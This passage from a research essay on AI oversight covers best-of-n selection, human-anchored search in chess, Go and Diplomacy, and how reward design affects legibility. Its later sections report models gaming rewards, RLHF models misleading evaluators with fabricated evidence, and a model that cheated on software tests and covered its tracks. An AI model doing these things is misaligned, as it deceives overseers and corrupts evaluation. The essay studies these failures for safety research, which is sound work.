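This trade can be a bad one. Suppose that one output in 10,000 solves a difficult problem, that one in a million does serious harm, and that the selector reliably identifies both kinds but prefers the harmful ones. Best-of-10,000 then returns a solution about 63% of the time and a harmful output about 1% of the time. Getting 100 solutions would take about 160 runs, and we should expect one or two of those runs to return a harmful output. The base distribution had 100 solutions for every harmful output, so selection has not improved the ratio.

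But this is the worst case, because it assumes that harmful outputs get the highest scores. If they score no better than average, selection at n = 10,000 almost eliminates them while still finding the solutions. Jermyn's argument is strongest when dangerous outputs tend to score highly. A deceptive AI's plan might well do so, because the AI would be trying to impress the selector, but a careless mistake usually wouldn't.

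A commenter on Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from imitation, not to make imitation models safer, and only in cases where the human data is safe and a little filtering is enough. The commenter thought the statistical trade-off mattered less than whether the data was safe, and suggested avoiding the trade-off by training a new model on the filtered outputs. That would work for one round, but over several rounds the effects of filtering would compound until the guarantee was lost.

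Another commenter's reason for proposing many small rounds was that nobody would ever have to ask the model for something extraordinary. The model could keep producing the work of a "fairly good" biologist while the standard for "fairly good" gradually rose. Jermyn thought this was better than asking for superhuman work directly, but not very comforting. He found it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average person to a dangerous system, with no sudden change for anyone to notice.

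### Building on imitation, and when its safety argument lapses

AI safety researchers Cole Wyeth and Steven Byrnes have debated online whether people can make an imitation model more capable without losing what made it safe. Wyeth proposes starting with a faithful imitation of a person and improving it gradually. At each stage, the person or the imitation may consult a slightly more capable advisor, and a new model then learns to imitate the result. Wyeth hopes for a mathematical framework in which whoever takes the advice can't expect to be harmed by it. The framework wouldn't need a definition of human values, because what counts as harm would depend on the recipient's own standards.

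Wyeth accepts that imitation isn't yet faithful enough for this, since today's models cope badly with situations unlike their training data. If other AI systems learn to handle such situations, Wyeth sees no reason why imitation models should lag far behind. If no system does, there is much less to fear, because the systems that worry Wyeth are the ones that can.

One reason, according to Byrnes, is that imitation may capture what a person knows at one moment but probably can't capture how that person works out something new over weeks or months. If so, the plan would lose that ability the first time it replaced a person with an imitation. Other kinds of learning don't have this weakness. Imitation would be useless for building a Go program if nobody had ever played Go, but AlphaZero would still have learned the game well because it trained by playing against itself.

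Letting an imitation model keep learning after it has finished copying people could make it more capable, but Byrnes argues that this gives up the argument for its safety. That argument applies to pure imitation, and the later training would also shape the system's behaviour. Byrnes's example is a program that learns Pac-Man from people who are always kind to the ghosts. If its developers then train it to increase its score, it will soon stop being kind.

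Wyeth answers that no second goal is necessary, because people learn, and a sufficiently faithful imitation of a person over a long period would learn the way that person does. To test this idea, Byrnes imagines a network trained on a complete record of AlphaZero's progress at chess up to grandmaster level. Byrnes thinks the network could not continue from there to a far superhuman level without further training. Wyeth thinks a future imitation learner could, if it had access to a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero did.

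Wyeth's defence of imitation is consistent, but nobody has yet achieved the kind of imitation it covers. Byrnes's objection applies to what developers already do, including selection followed by retraining. The protection from imitation can be partly lost, and the mathematics of best-of-n shows how quickly it shrinks over repeated rounds. Suppose the imitated Pac-Man players attack the ghosts in one game in 1,000, and those games always score highest. If developers keep the best of ten games and retrain on the winners, the program attacks in 1% of games. After a second round it attacks in about 10%, after a third in 63%, and after a fourth in practically all of them, so almost nothing remains of the players' kindness to the ghosts.

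## Chess, Go and Diplomacy: how human-like play stays as it gets stronger

Developers can penalize a program for departing from human play while it searches for better moves, which could slow the kind of drift in the Pac-Man example. Games are a good test of this because researchers can compare a program's moves with millions of recorded human ones and measure its strength by how often it wins.

### Searching ahead from an anchor

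Strong chess and Go programs often look ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which examines one line of play at a time and uses most of its computation on promising lines. Jacob and colleagues combined it with imitation models, which learn from human games to estimate how likely a person is to play each move and who will win.

To extend a line, the program picks the move with the highest total of

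estimated value + c × human probability × √(lines examined from here) ÷ (lines through this move + 1)

When the program reaches a position it hasn't seen before, it estimates who will win from there and updates the values of all the moves that led to it. Then it starts another line. After 50 lines, it plays each move with a probability proportional to the number of lines that went through that move.

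Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that people often play, and the bonus shrinks as the program examines a move more. The result is close to choosing the move probabilities that maximise

expected value − λ × KL divergence between human play and the program's play

Here λ is the weight of the penalty for departing from human play, and it rises with c. The program imitates people if c is very large and chooses the move with the highest estimated value if c is close to zero. In between, it trades off estimated value against staying close to the imitation model.

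Jacob and colleagues tried this with three Maia networks and with a Go network trained on about 73,000 professional games. They counted how often the program's favourite move was the one the person had actually played:

| Setting | Maia1100 | Maia1500 | Maia1900 | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| c = 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| c = 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 58.3% |
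| c = 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| c = 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| c = 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search makes every model match human moves slightly more often, but search with a weak anchor makes every model match them less often than no search. The differences are small, but the margin of error is only about 0.1 points. Maia's developers had earlier found that search made its predictions much worse, but they used a standard engine's settings, so the strength of the anchor probably explains why their result differed.

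Search also made the models much stronger. Jacob and colleagues played 1,000 games at each setting between the model with search and the same model without it. At some settings, the model with search won more than 90% of its games and still predicted people better than the model without it.

A program can become stronger and more human-like at the same time because search adds the calculation that the networks lack on their own. Adding search raised agreement with human moves by 0.2 points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 points at 1500 and 1.1 points at 1900, as one would expect if stronger players plan more.

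The same explanation limits how far the result extends. Winning 90% of games corresponds to a lead of about 380 rating points, and Maia1900 started out hundreds of points below the players it imitates. Search may therefore have done little more than bring it up to their level, but Jacob and colleagues didn't test it against people. A program that already plays as well as the people it imitates can improve only by denoising or by playing moves that those people choose less often.

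### What agreement with human moves can miss

A match rate is an average, so rare but important exceptions barely change it. If a program played a bizarre move in one position out of 200, its match rate would fall by at most half a percentage point, less than Maia1900 gained from search. A program with search could therefore match people more often than the network alone and still occasionally play a move no competent person would. Jacob and colleagues found that search, after a correction, also gave higher probabilities to the moves people made. This comparison is fuller, but it is also insensitive to strange moves with very small probabilities.

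The match rate also measures only whether play is recognisable. If the program makes the same blunder as a 1900-rated player, the match rate goes up. An overseer wants to know whether a competent person would notice the blunder. To find out, researchers would have to show people the program's good and bad moves and see whether they could tell them apart. Chess players have little need for such a test, because a stronger engine or the result of the game can show whether the program played well.

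### Diplomacy, where partners have to understand you

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. Players can order their units to support someone else's attack or defence. They rarely get far without such help, although only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to propose alliances through their moves.

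In Diplomacy, an offer of alliance fails if the other player misreads it, whereas a good chess move works even if the opponent doesn't understand it. DORA, which learned Diplomacy only by playing against itself, became superhuman at a two-player version. In the full game, it did badly with anyone but copies of itself because it had developed conventions that nobody else shared.

Jacob and colleagues therefore designed a method called piKL, which extends anchored search to games with simultaneous moves. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best balance between a high score and human-like play is

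new probability of an action ∝ human probability × e^(expected score ÷ λ)

where ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose people choose one action 40% of the time and another one time in 10,000. For the rare action to become as likely as the common one, its expected score must be higher by λ × ln(4,000), or about 8.3 × λ. At λ = 0.1 that is 83 percentage points, which almost never happens. At λ = 0.001 it is less than one point. The program also considers only about 30 likely actions per player, so it would seldom consider the rare one at all.

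This penalty gives a much weaker guarantee than best-of-n, which can multiply an output's probability by at most n. With scores between 0 and 1, the formula can multiply an action's probability by up to e^(1/λ), which is about 22,000 at λ = 0.1 and about 3 × 10^43 at λ = 0.01.

With the penalty set at λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as accurately as plain imitation did, and it averaged 1.4 times the imitation model's score when playing against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and predicted human orders about 6% better. This mild pull towards human play made the program stronger, which makes sense in a game where players depend on one another. Two programs trained by self-play predicted only 29% and 38% of human orders.

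*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the same penalty during training. Its agent, Diplodocus, learned by playing against itself, but at every turn the search penalised departures from a fixed model of human play. The training games mixed players with strong and weak penalties. When Diplodocus plays, it assumes that other players' penalties vary, and from the second turn on it chooses its own orders under a very weak one, λ = 0.0001. Its human-like habits must therefore come mainly from its training and its expectation that others will play like people.

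Starting from imitation was not enough to preserve those habits. One comparison program began as an imitation model, then trained without a penalty and drifted away from human play as training went on, much as one would expect from Byrnes's argument about Pac-Man. By contrast, Diplodocus-High improved greatly while still predicting human orders well.

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. Diplodocus-High averaged 27% of the score, compared with an equal share of about 14%, and ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games. A person who averaged 25% ranked second. Diplodocus-Low, a version trained under a wider range of penalties, averaged 26% and ranked third. The margins of error were several points, so the tournament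 doesn't prove that either version is better than the best people.

### Experts recognised the play but disagreed about its quality

The most useful evidence about oversight comes from a smaller part of that study. Three Diplomacy experts each reviewed seven games by every agent, without knowing which agent was which. The agents included DORA and BRBot. Bakhtin and colleagues had trained BRBot to do as well as possible against imitations of people, with no penalty on its own play.

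| Agent | Tournament rank | Average score | Expert 1 on its strength | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | Practical but boring | Strong | Generally strong |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | Exceptional | Very weak | Very strong |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | Better than an average human | Fairly weak | Middling |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | Not great | Very weak | Poor |

All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the most human-like agent, and all three also chose a version as the strongest. Expert 3 found Diplodocus-Low "stronger than a human in certain ways while still being very human-like", though it made some moves this expert wouldn't have expected from a person. By this test, a program can play at expert level or slightly above and still seem human-like.

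The experts were much less reliable as judges of quality. They agreed that DORA was poor but disagreed about Diplodocus-Low. Expert 2 called it very weak because it often seemed to abandon its own position for doubtful adventures, while the other two thought it was superb. Expert 1 thought some of Diplodocus-High's tactics were below human standards, although it finished ahead of everyone. The experts reviewed different games, which may account for some of the disagreement, and an agent that wins overall can still make bad moves. But the experts were reviewing finished games. An overseer who must approve each order before anyone knows the result has a harder job, and one who shared Expert 2's opinion might have vetoed some of the play that earned Diplodocus-Low third place.

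Such a veto would be a failure of completeness in Kirchner and colleagues' sense. The reviews don't test soundness, because no agent was trying to fool the experts.

### How AlphaGo came to play move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In *8 years later*, Lee recalls that he expected to win easily. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game is now the standard example of an AI doing something no person would think of.

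Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) describes two neural networks that guide the program's search. The policy network suggests likely moves, which narrows the search, and the value network estimates who will win, so the program needn't follow every line to the end. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, and the value network on games the program had played against itself.

Google put the chance of a person playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search could still reach such a move because it used the same kind of bonus as the anchored search in Jacob and colleagues' experiments. Suppose people would play one move 40% of the time and another one time in 10,000, and that both seem equally good. After 50 lines, half of them through the common move, that move's bonus is still about 150 times as large as the rare move's. But as the search continues, the common move's bonus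 shrinks and the rare move's grows. After about 8,000 lines the two are equal, whatever the value of c, and the program tries the rare move. If the move turns out well, the program examines it more often.

A long search therefore weakens the anchor even if the settings stay the same. Jacob and colleagues' programs examined 50 lines per move. AlphaGo had far more time. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that both players used their full two hours in the second game.

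In a long search, even a slight advantage in estimated value can outweigh a strong human preference for another move. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* infers that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome its low human probability, but that may not follow. With c = 1 and values running from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, a search of 100,000 lines would explore the rare move as often as the common one if its value were a quarter of a percentage point higher. AlphaGo's own settings would give a different figure.

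The source of the value estimates matters more. In the chess experiments, both the suggested moves and the value estimates came from human games. AlphaGo's suggested moves also came from human play, but its value estimates came largely from self-play, so its search could favour a move for reasons absent from the human record. AlphaGo therefore shows how far selection can go when the selector has learned from something other than people, but it is much weaker evidence about a selector that has learned human tastes.

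### How experts judged the move, then and later

The move was a familiar shape called a shoulder hit, played farther from the edge of the board than usual. According to the LessWrong discussion *what was so great about move 37*, the commentator Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, thinking it had been entered wrongly. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply.

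Move 37 was good and surprising, but it probably didn't decide the game. The main developer of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, writes in the LessWrong discussion that, by modern programs' estimates, the move hardly changed either player's chances, Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about as good. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), calls the move decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* and says that the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. The developer's analysis is more convincing because anyone can repeat it with KataGo.

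KataGo's policy network, which learned from self-play, gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. Its developer concludes that finding the move takes intuition rather than deep calculation. The possible continuations are fairly obvious, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting positions will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves. The developer doubts that anyone could put a real explanation into words.

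Move 37 was not easy for an overseer in 2016 to recognise, check or understand. Redmond's first reaction was to correct it. If AlphaGo had needed human approval for each move, its overseers might well have rejected a good one.

The move's low probability is weaker evidence than it seems, however. Lee won the fourth game with a brilliant move, move 78, which Google also rated at 1 in 10,000. A Go player has hundreds of possible moves. If 200 of them each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the player will choose one of the 200 about 2% of the time, or about twice in a game of 100 moves a side. So people may play such moves fairly often, even though each particular one is rare. Most are presumably mistakes, and a few are brilliant. An overseer therefore can't tell from a move's low probability under a model of human play whether it is inhuman, foolish or inspired.

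How well people can check a program's moves also depends on the position. KataGo's developer says that professionals still occasionally out-calculate the best programs in sharp positions, where precise sequences of moves decide the outcome. Nobody outplays them by better judgement of small, long-term advantages. People can sometimes catch a program's error when they can prove it by calculation, but they have much less chance when the move depends on judgement alone.

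### AlphaZero, which imitated nobody

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned only by playing against itself, so it shows how a strong program plays without any anchor to human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still found many human chess concepts in the program's network. Good chess ideas may be useful enough for any strong learner to discover.

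The resemblance may be weakest in the layers where it would help an overseer most. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which do more to produce its strong play.

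Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, asked whether people could learn the unfamiliar part. They looked for concepts in four steps:

1. They found positions in which AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another. For each, they looked for a simple pattern in the network's internal state that was stronger throughout the preferred line.
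2. They compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters and kept only patterns that carried information missing from the human games.
3. They showed examples of each pattern to another network that didn't know the concept, and kept those that helped it improve at similar positions.
4. They collected further positions that illustrated each remaining concept and turned them into chess puzzles.

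In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to recover, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, while AlphaZero combines ideas more freely.

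Four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to solve such puzzles and then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions. Afterwards they chose AlphaZero's moves more often, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. So at least the best human players can come to understand some superhuman play when they have suitable examples.

It is harder to say how much the grandmasters gained from the concepts themselves. The study included only four of them, and part of their improvement might have come from practice at an unusual kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues measured how well the grandmasters' moves agreed with AlphaZero's, not whether they won more games. The researchers had also discarded any concept that the other network couldn't learn, so the study is little guide to concepts that are hard to teach. The grandmasters learned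 from examples because the concepts were hard to name without oversimplifying them. An overseer who learns a concept this way may recognise good moves without being able to explain them.

### What Go players took from the programs

Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for about ten years. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* reports that Fan Hui, a professional who lost to AlphaGo before Lee did, said playing it had made him a better player. KataGo's developer says popular opening patterns have changed a lot. When a later version of AlphaGo won 60 games in a row against people, its opponents were often badly behind after the opening, by the programs' estimates. The developer thinks this would happen less today.

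But the developer doubts that the new openings matter much in games between people, who make larger mistakes later on. The developer thinks fast and consistent feedback is the bigger benefit, because a player can go through a finished game with a program, find the mistakes and practise avoiding them. Professionals who now find a move like move 37 natural probably came to see it that way through such practice, without learning a principle they could state. This is one well-placed person's opinion, but it fits the way the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

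Players can adopt a program's moves without understanding them. An amateur in the LessWrong discussion says some opening variations have practically disappeared from ordinary players' games, although playing them wouldn't lose the game. Players dropped them because they had heard that the programs rated them poorly, and most lack the skill to see why.

Moves can become recognisable without people getting any better at checking them. An opening that looked alien in 2016 may now be common, and an imitation model trained on recent games would give it a high probability. Closeness to human play is then weaker evidence that people understand the moves, because people copied some of them from machines.

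Go players can at least test what they have copied, because they will lose games if an opening suits them badly. People who copy a business strategy seldom have such a clear test.

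## What the selector rewards: correct but unreadable, or convincing but wrong

Every game of Go has a winner, so a program that scores moves by how often they lead to victory has a fairly trustworthy selector. Developers who want better essays, proofs or computer programs have to decide how to score them. If they only compare the final answer with a known one, training can produce solutions that are right but that nobody can follow. They can instead score the whole output by how good it looks to people, or by a model's prediction of their opinions, but this can produce solutions that people readily accept even when they are wrong.

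### Scoring only the final answer

Before testing a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct final answers to school math problems, which a program checked. The model came from the GPT-4 family and already wrote readable solutions because it had learned from human-written mathematics. The training made it more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although they still ended in the right answer.

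The researchers asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training, with up to 45 seconds for each solution. Each judge saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage and got no feedback. The judges could reliably tell which of the original model's solutions were correct, but they were less accurate and slower with the trained model's. The decline was steepest on problems the model could not reliably solve, which is where an overseer is most useful.

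Some of this decline may reflect the time limit, since longer solutions take longer to read. More time would help less with text that makes no sense. The judges could also often solve the school problems themselves and compare their answers with the model's. Overseers of superhuman work couldn't do this, so an unreadable solution would probably be a bigger obstacle for them.

The reward explains much of the result. It reinforces any habit that makes a correct answer more likely, such as trying several methods, even if the text becomes tedious. It doesn't correct habits that have no effect on the answer, so the wording can drift. Kirchner and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour, but only slightly. They note that stopping training earlier would have produced a less accurate but more readable model, although they know of no principled way to choose when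 to stop.

### Scoring what looks right

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn an imitation model into a helpful assistant. Developers collect people's ratings of the model's outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the original model to score well with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at persuading people.

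In their reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. The researchers tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers.

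In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote solutions to difficult problems. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple. Passing the two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

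Training increased approval in all three experiments, but correctness barely improved:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

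With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance, even though they put in at least as much effort as before. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained reading model's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent. The original model's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. Both models made up evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. In one case it included economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

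The trained programs were harder to read as well as more misleading. They used fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job), and their logic was more tangled. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their own tests, and the trained model had become good at passing simple tests. For one problem, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set, but it was clearly organised, so the evaluator easily found its mistake.

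The evaluators had three minutes for a passage that would take an ordinary reader about 15. A typical passage had roughly 3,700 words (about 5,000 tokens), so they could only search it for relevant parts. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill or time, so the results don't show how much better a careful expert would do. The programming result is statistically weaker than the others because it comes from only ten people, though nine of them made more mistakes after the model's training.

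But giving raters more time might not prevent the problem. The task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best, and it still produced the largest rise in evaluators' errors.

An automatic detector didn't help either. Other researchers had trained a model to write flawed programs deliberately, and found that a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state could identify those programs almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues improved the method, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. A detector that works on deliberate sabotage may therefore miss misleading work that arises from ordinary training.

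### When the reward is the truth

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect reward. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness improved in both tasks, and wrong outputs misled people far less than after training that rewarded looking correct. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the misleading behaviour.

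Evaluators generally found the reading model's explanations unconvincing and often chose "unsure". With the programs, they became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better, so training for correctness doesn't always make work harder to judge.

The difference probably depends on how the text affects the score. The reading model stated its answer first and argued for it afterwards, so the argument couldn't affect the reward and training put no pressure on it to improve. A program has no separate explanation, because the tests run the text itself. In the mathematics experiment, training changed the written working a great deal because the working helped the model reach the answer, but the reward didn't favour clarity. Such reasoning seems the most likely to become unreadable.

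A model can also pass a test of correctness by cheating. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. It cheated more often than any other publicly tested model. Estimates of the length of task it could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. A selector that accepts such work is scoring whether it passes the test rather than whether it is correct.

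Learned selectors break down more easily. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model purely to please their verifier, without checking its answers. Its accuracy eventually collapsed, and they stopped each round of training when it fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the resulting mistakes generally made it harder to fool in the next round, but a small pilot study found no clear change in how well people judged the solutions. (The pilot had design flaws, so this is weak evidence.)

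People can easily recognise some of the wrong outputs that fool a selector. In another of their experiments, the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the computing power of the model it was judging. Asked the age of a girl's father, the model wrote at length about defining "useful concepts" and answered 385 dollars. Wen and colleagues point out that exploiting a reward model does less harm when people can recognise the bad output and reject it. The danger is greater when the selector and the overseer share the same weaknesses, which is likely when the selector is a reward model trained on human ratings.

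### What carries over to best-of-n

These experiments trained the model instead of choosing among its outputs, but Gui and colleagues show that the two methods are closely related in theory. Both start with the original model's probabilities and increase them for outputs with higher scores. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model ideally leads to the same kind of formula that Jacob and colleagues used in Diplomacy. The formula multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score ÷ λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

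Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so it makes any output at most n times as likely, however large the scores are. Reinforcement learning also uses their size. Suppose a reward model gives good essays a score of 2 and, because of a flaw, gives a certain kind of nonsense a score of 20. The original model writes that nonsense once in ten million attempts. Best-of-16 would return it at most once in 625,000 uses. With λ = 1, ideal reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of nonsense relative to a good essay by e^18, or about 66 million, and the trained model would write nonsense 87% of the time.

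Actual training can move the model even further from imitation, for the same reasons that repeated rounds of selection and retraining can. A habit once too rare to appear can become common enough for training to reinforce, and the model can end up writing things the imitation model almost never would. The penalty is an imperfect safeguard because, as Gui and colleagues note, developers have to estimate the KL divergence from a limited number of samples, and training may exploit errors in the estimate.

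For these reasons, the unintelligible solutions in the mathematics experiment are poor evidence about best-of-n. If the selector marks answers only as right or wrong and chooses at random among the right ones, the winner is a random pick from the original model's correct solutions. Increasing n makes it more likely that at least one draw is correct, but it doesn't make the correct solutions any stranger. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time and writes gibberish 1% of the time, at most 1.7% of correct winners can be gibberish. This limit doesn't help on very hard problems. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time and still writes gibberish 1% of the time, every correct winner could be gibberish, although that would be a strange coincidence in a model that imitates people well.

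Convincing errors carry over much more easily, because people already write them. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers to a hard question are right and persuasive, 10% are wrong but equally persuasive, and the other 85% are obviously wrong. A reader accepts anything persuasive. Choosing the most persuasive of 16 draws has this effect:

| | One draw | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5% | 31% |
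| Wrong but persuasive | 10% | 62% |
| Obviously wrong | 85% | 7% |
| Wrong answers that the reader accepts | 11% | 89% |

The answers are six times as likely to be right, but the reader now catches hardly any of the wrong ones, because the selector has removed the errors the reader could have caught. Each selected answer is something the original model would have written fairly often, so all of them could be recognisable as human work.

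None of these studies tested this prediction directly by varying n for a fixed model and measuring how well people judged the winners. Kirchner and colleagues came closest. They gave a verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, varied the total, and recorded how often it ranked a correct solution first. Verifiers from later rounds of training did better. But the judge was a model, and the researchers fixed the share of correct solutions at half, which isn't possible when drawing n outputs in practice. A direct test would draw different numbers of outputs from one model, select the winners by appearance, and show them to people who didn't know how many outputs each was chosen from.

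### How readable reasoning text has stayed

Many recent models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and developers often reward them mainly for getting the answer right. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model this way to make R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning and, unusually, no human examples of reasoning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

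*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. It attributes this to the base model's training on several languages, mostly English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek built a second model, R1. It first trained R1 on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking, then rewarded it for keeping to one language as well as for solving problems.

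The language reward lowered R1's performance. Some of the language mixing may have been useful, or the extra requirement may have interfered with the main one. The finished R1 still scored 79.8% on AIME, higher than R1-Zero, but it had also had further training on other data, so its higher score doesn't rule out that readability reduced performance.

R1's reasoning remained hard for people to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated four kinds of reasoning text and gave R1's the lowest ratings for predictability, comprehensibility, interpretability and faithfulness to the facts provided. They rated summaries and explanations of R1's reasoning higher, and correct steps generated by a conventional algorithm highest. These ratings measure people's impressions, not whether they could find a mistake. The two shouldn't be treated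 as the same, because in the RLHF experiments the more convincing arguments were also the ones that misled people most.

More recent models haven't clearly reversed the trend. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, that the reasoning text of Mythos 5 was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The model's training involved much more than rewards for correct answers, so this comparison can't show what caused the difference.

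Strange text is a more serious problem when the model uses it to reason. An overseer can skip meaningless clutter between readable steps, but can't follow the argument if the model reasons in a private code.

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (late 2025) mostly found clutter in the models' reasoning. The researchers took two small models trained on R1's outputs and trained them further on mathematics. With a high sampling temperature during training, which makes improbable words more common, the smaller model learned to produce correct answers amid random fragments of code and foreign scripts. In one solution about saving for a phone, it subtracted $240 from $800 and divided the remaining $560 by $80 a week, with nonsense between the steps. The necessary calculations nearly always appeared in plain English, and the model seemed to have learned to ignore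 the rest.

The researchers also tried to produce useful but unreadable reasoning on purpose:

- **Rewarding short answers:** they hoped the larger model would compress its reasoning into a kind of shorthand. Under tight limits it mostly guessed instead. In one run that gradually tightened the limit, accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, while the reasoning stayed generally legible.
- **Rewarding distance from the original model:** this reversed the usual penalty on KL divergence. Models often solved the problem in ordinary language and then added hundreds of repeated symbols at the end, which took them further from the original without changing the part that matters to a reader.

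These findings are moderately reassuring, but the models were small, the problems were mostly easy, and the conditions that produced the strangest text were unrealistic. A larger model might find a shorthand that a small one can't. The researchers also used another language model to score readability, and *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, posted in April 2026, describes the limits of that method. The paper also reports that the illegible reasoning seen in OpenAI's models was hard to reproduce in openly available ones. Finding no private code in small open models is therefore weak evidence about the most capable models.

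Roytburg (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tests legibility more strictly, by whether weaker models can follow and check the reasoning of stronger ones. Roytburg objects that existing efficiency-based measures favour concise reasoning and overlook thoroughness, although an overseer may need steps that an expert would leave out. Openly available reward models don't track this kind of legibility, so a developer who selected outputs with one would have no reason to expect the winners to be easier for a weaker overseer to check.

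### Learning what the grader wants

A model can score well without representing that a selector exists, by picking up habits that happened to be rewarded, such as writing programs that pass simple tests. A more capable model might instead infer what the selector rewards and produce that. The two models' outputs can look identical until the selector's criteria change.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the cases apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of programming and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote programs. If the model follows the grader, each copy will write in the style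 that the grader prefers according to its documents.

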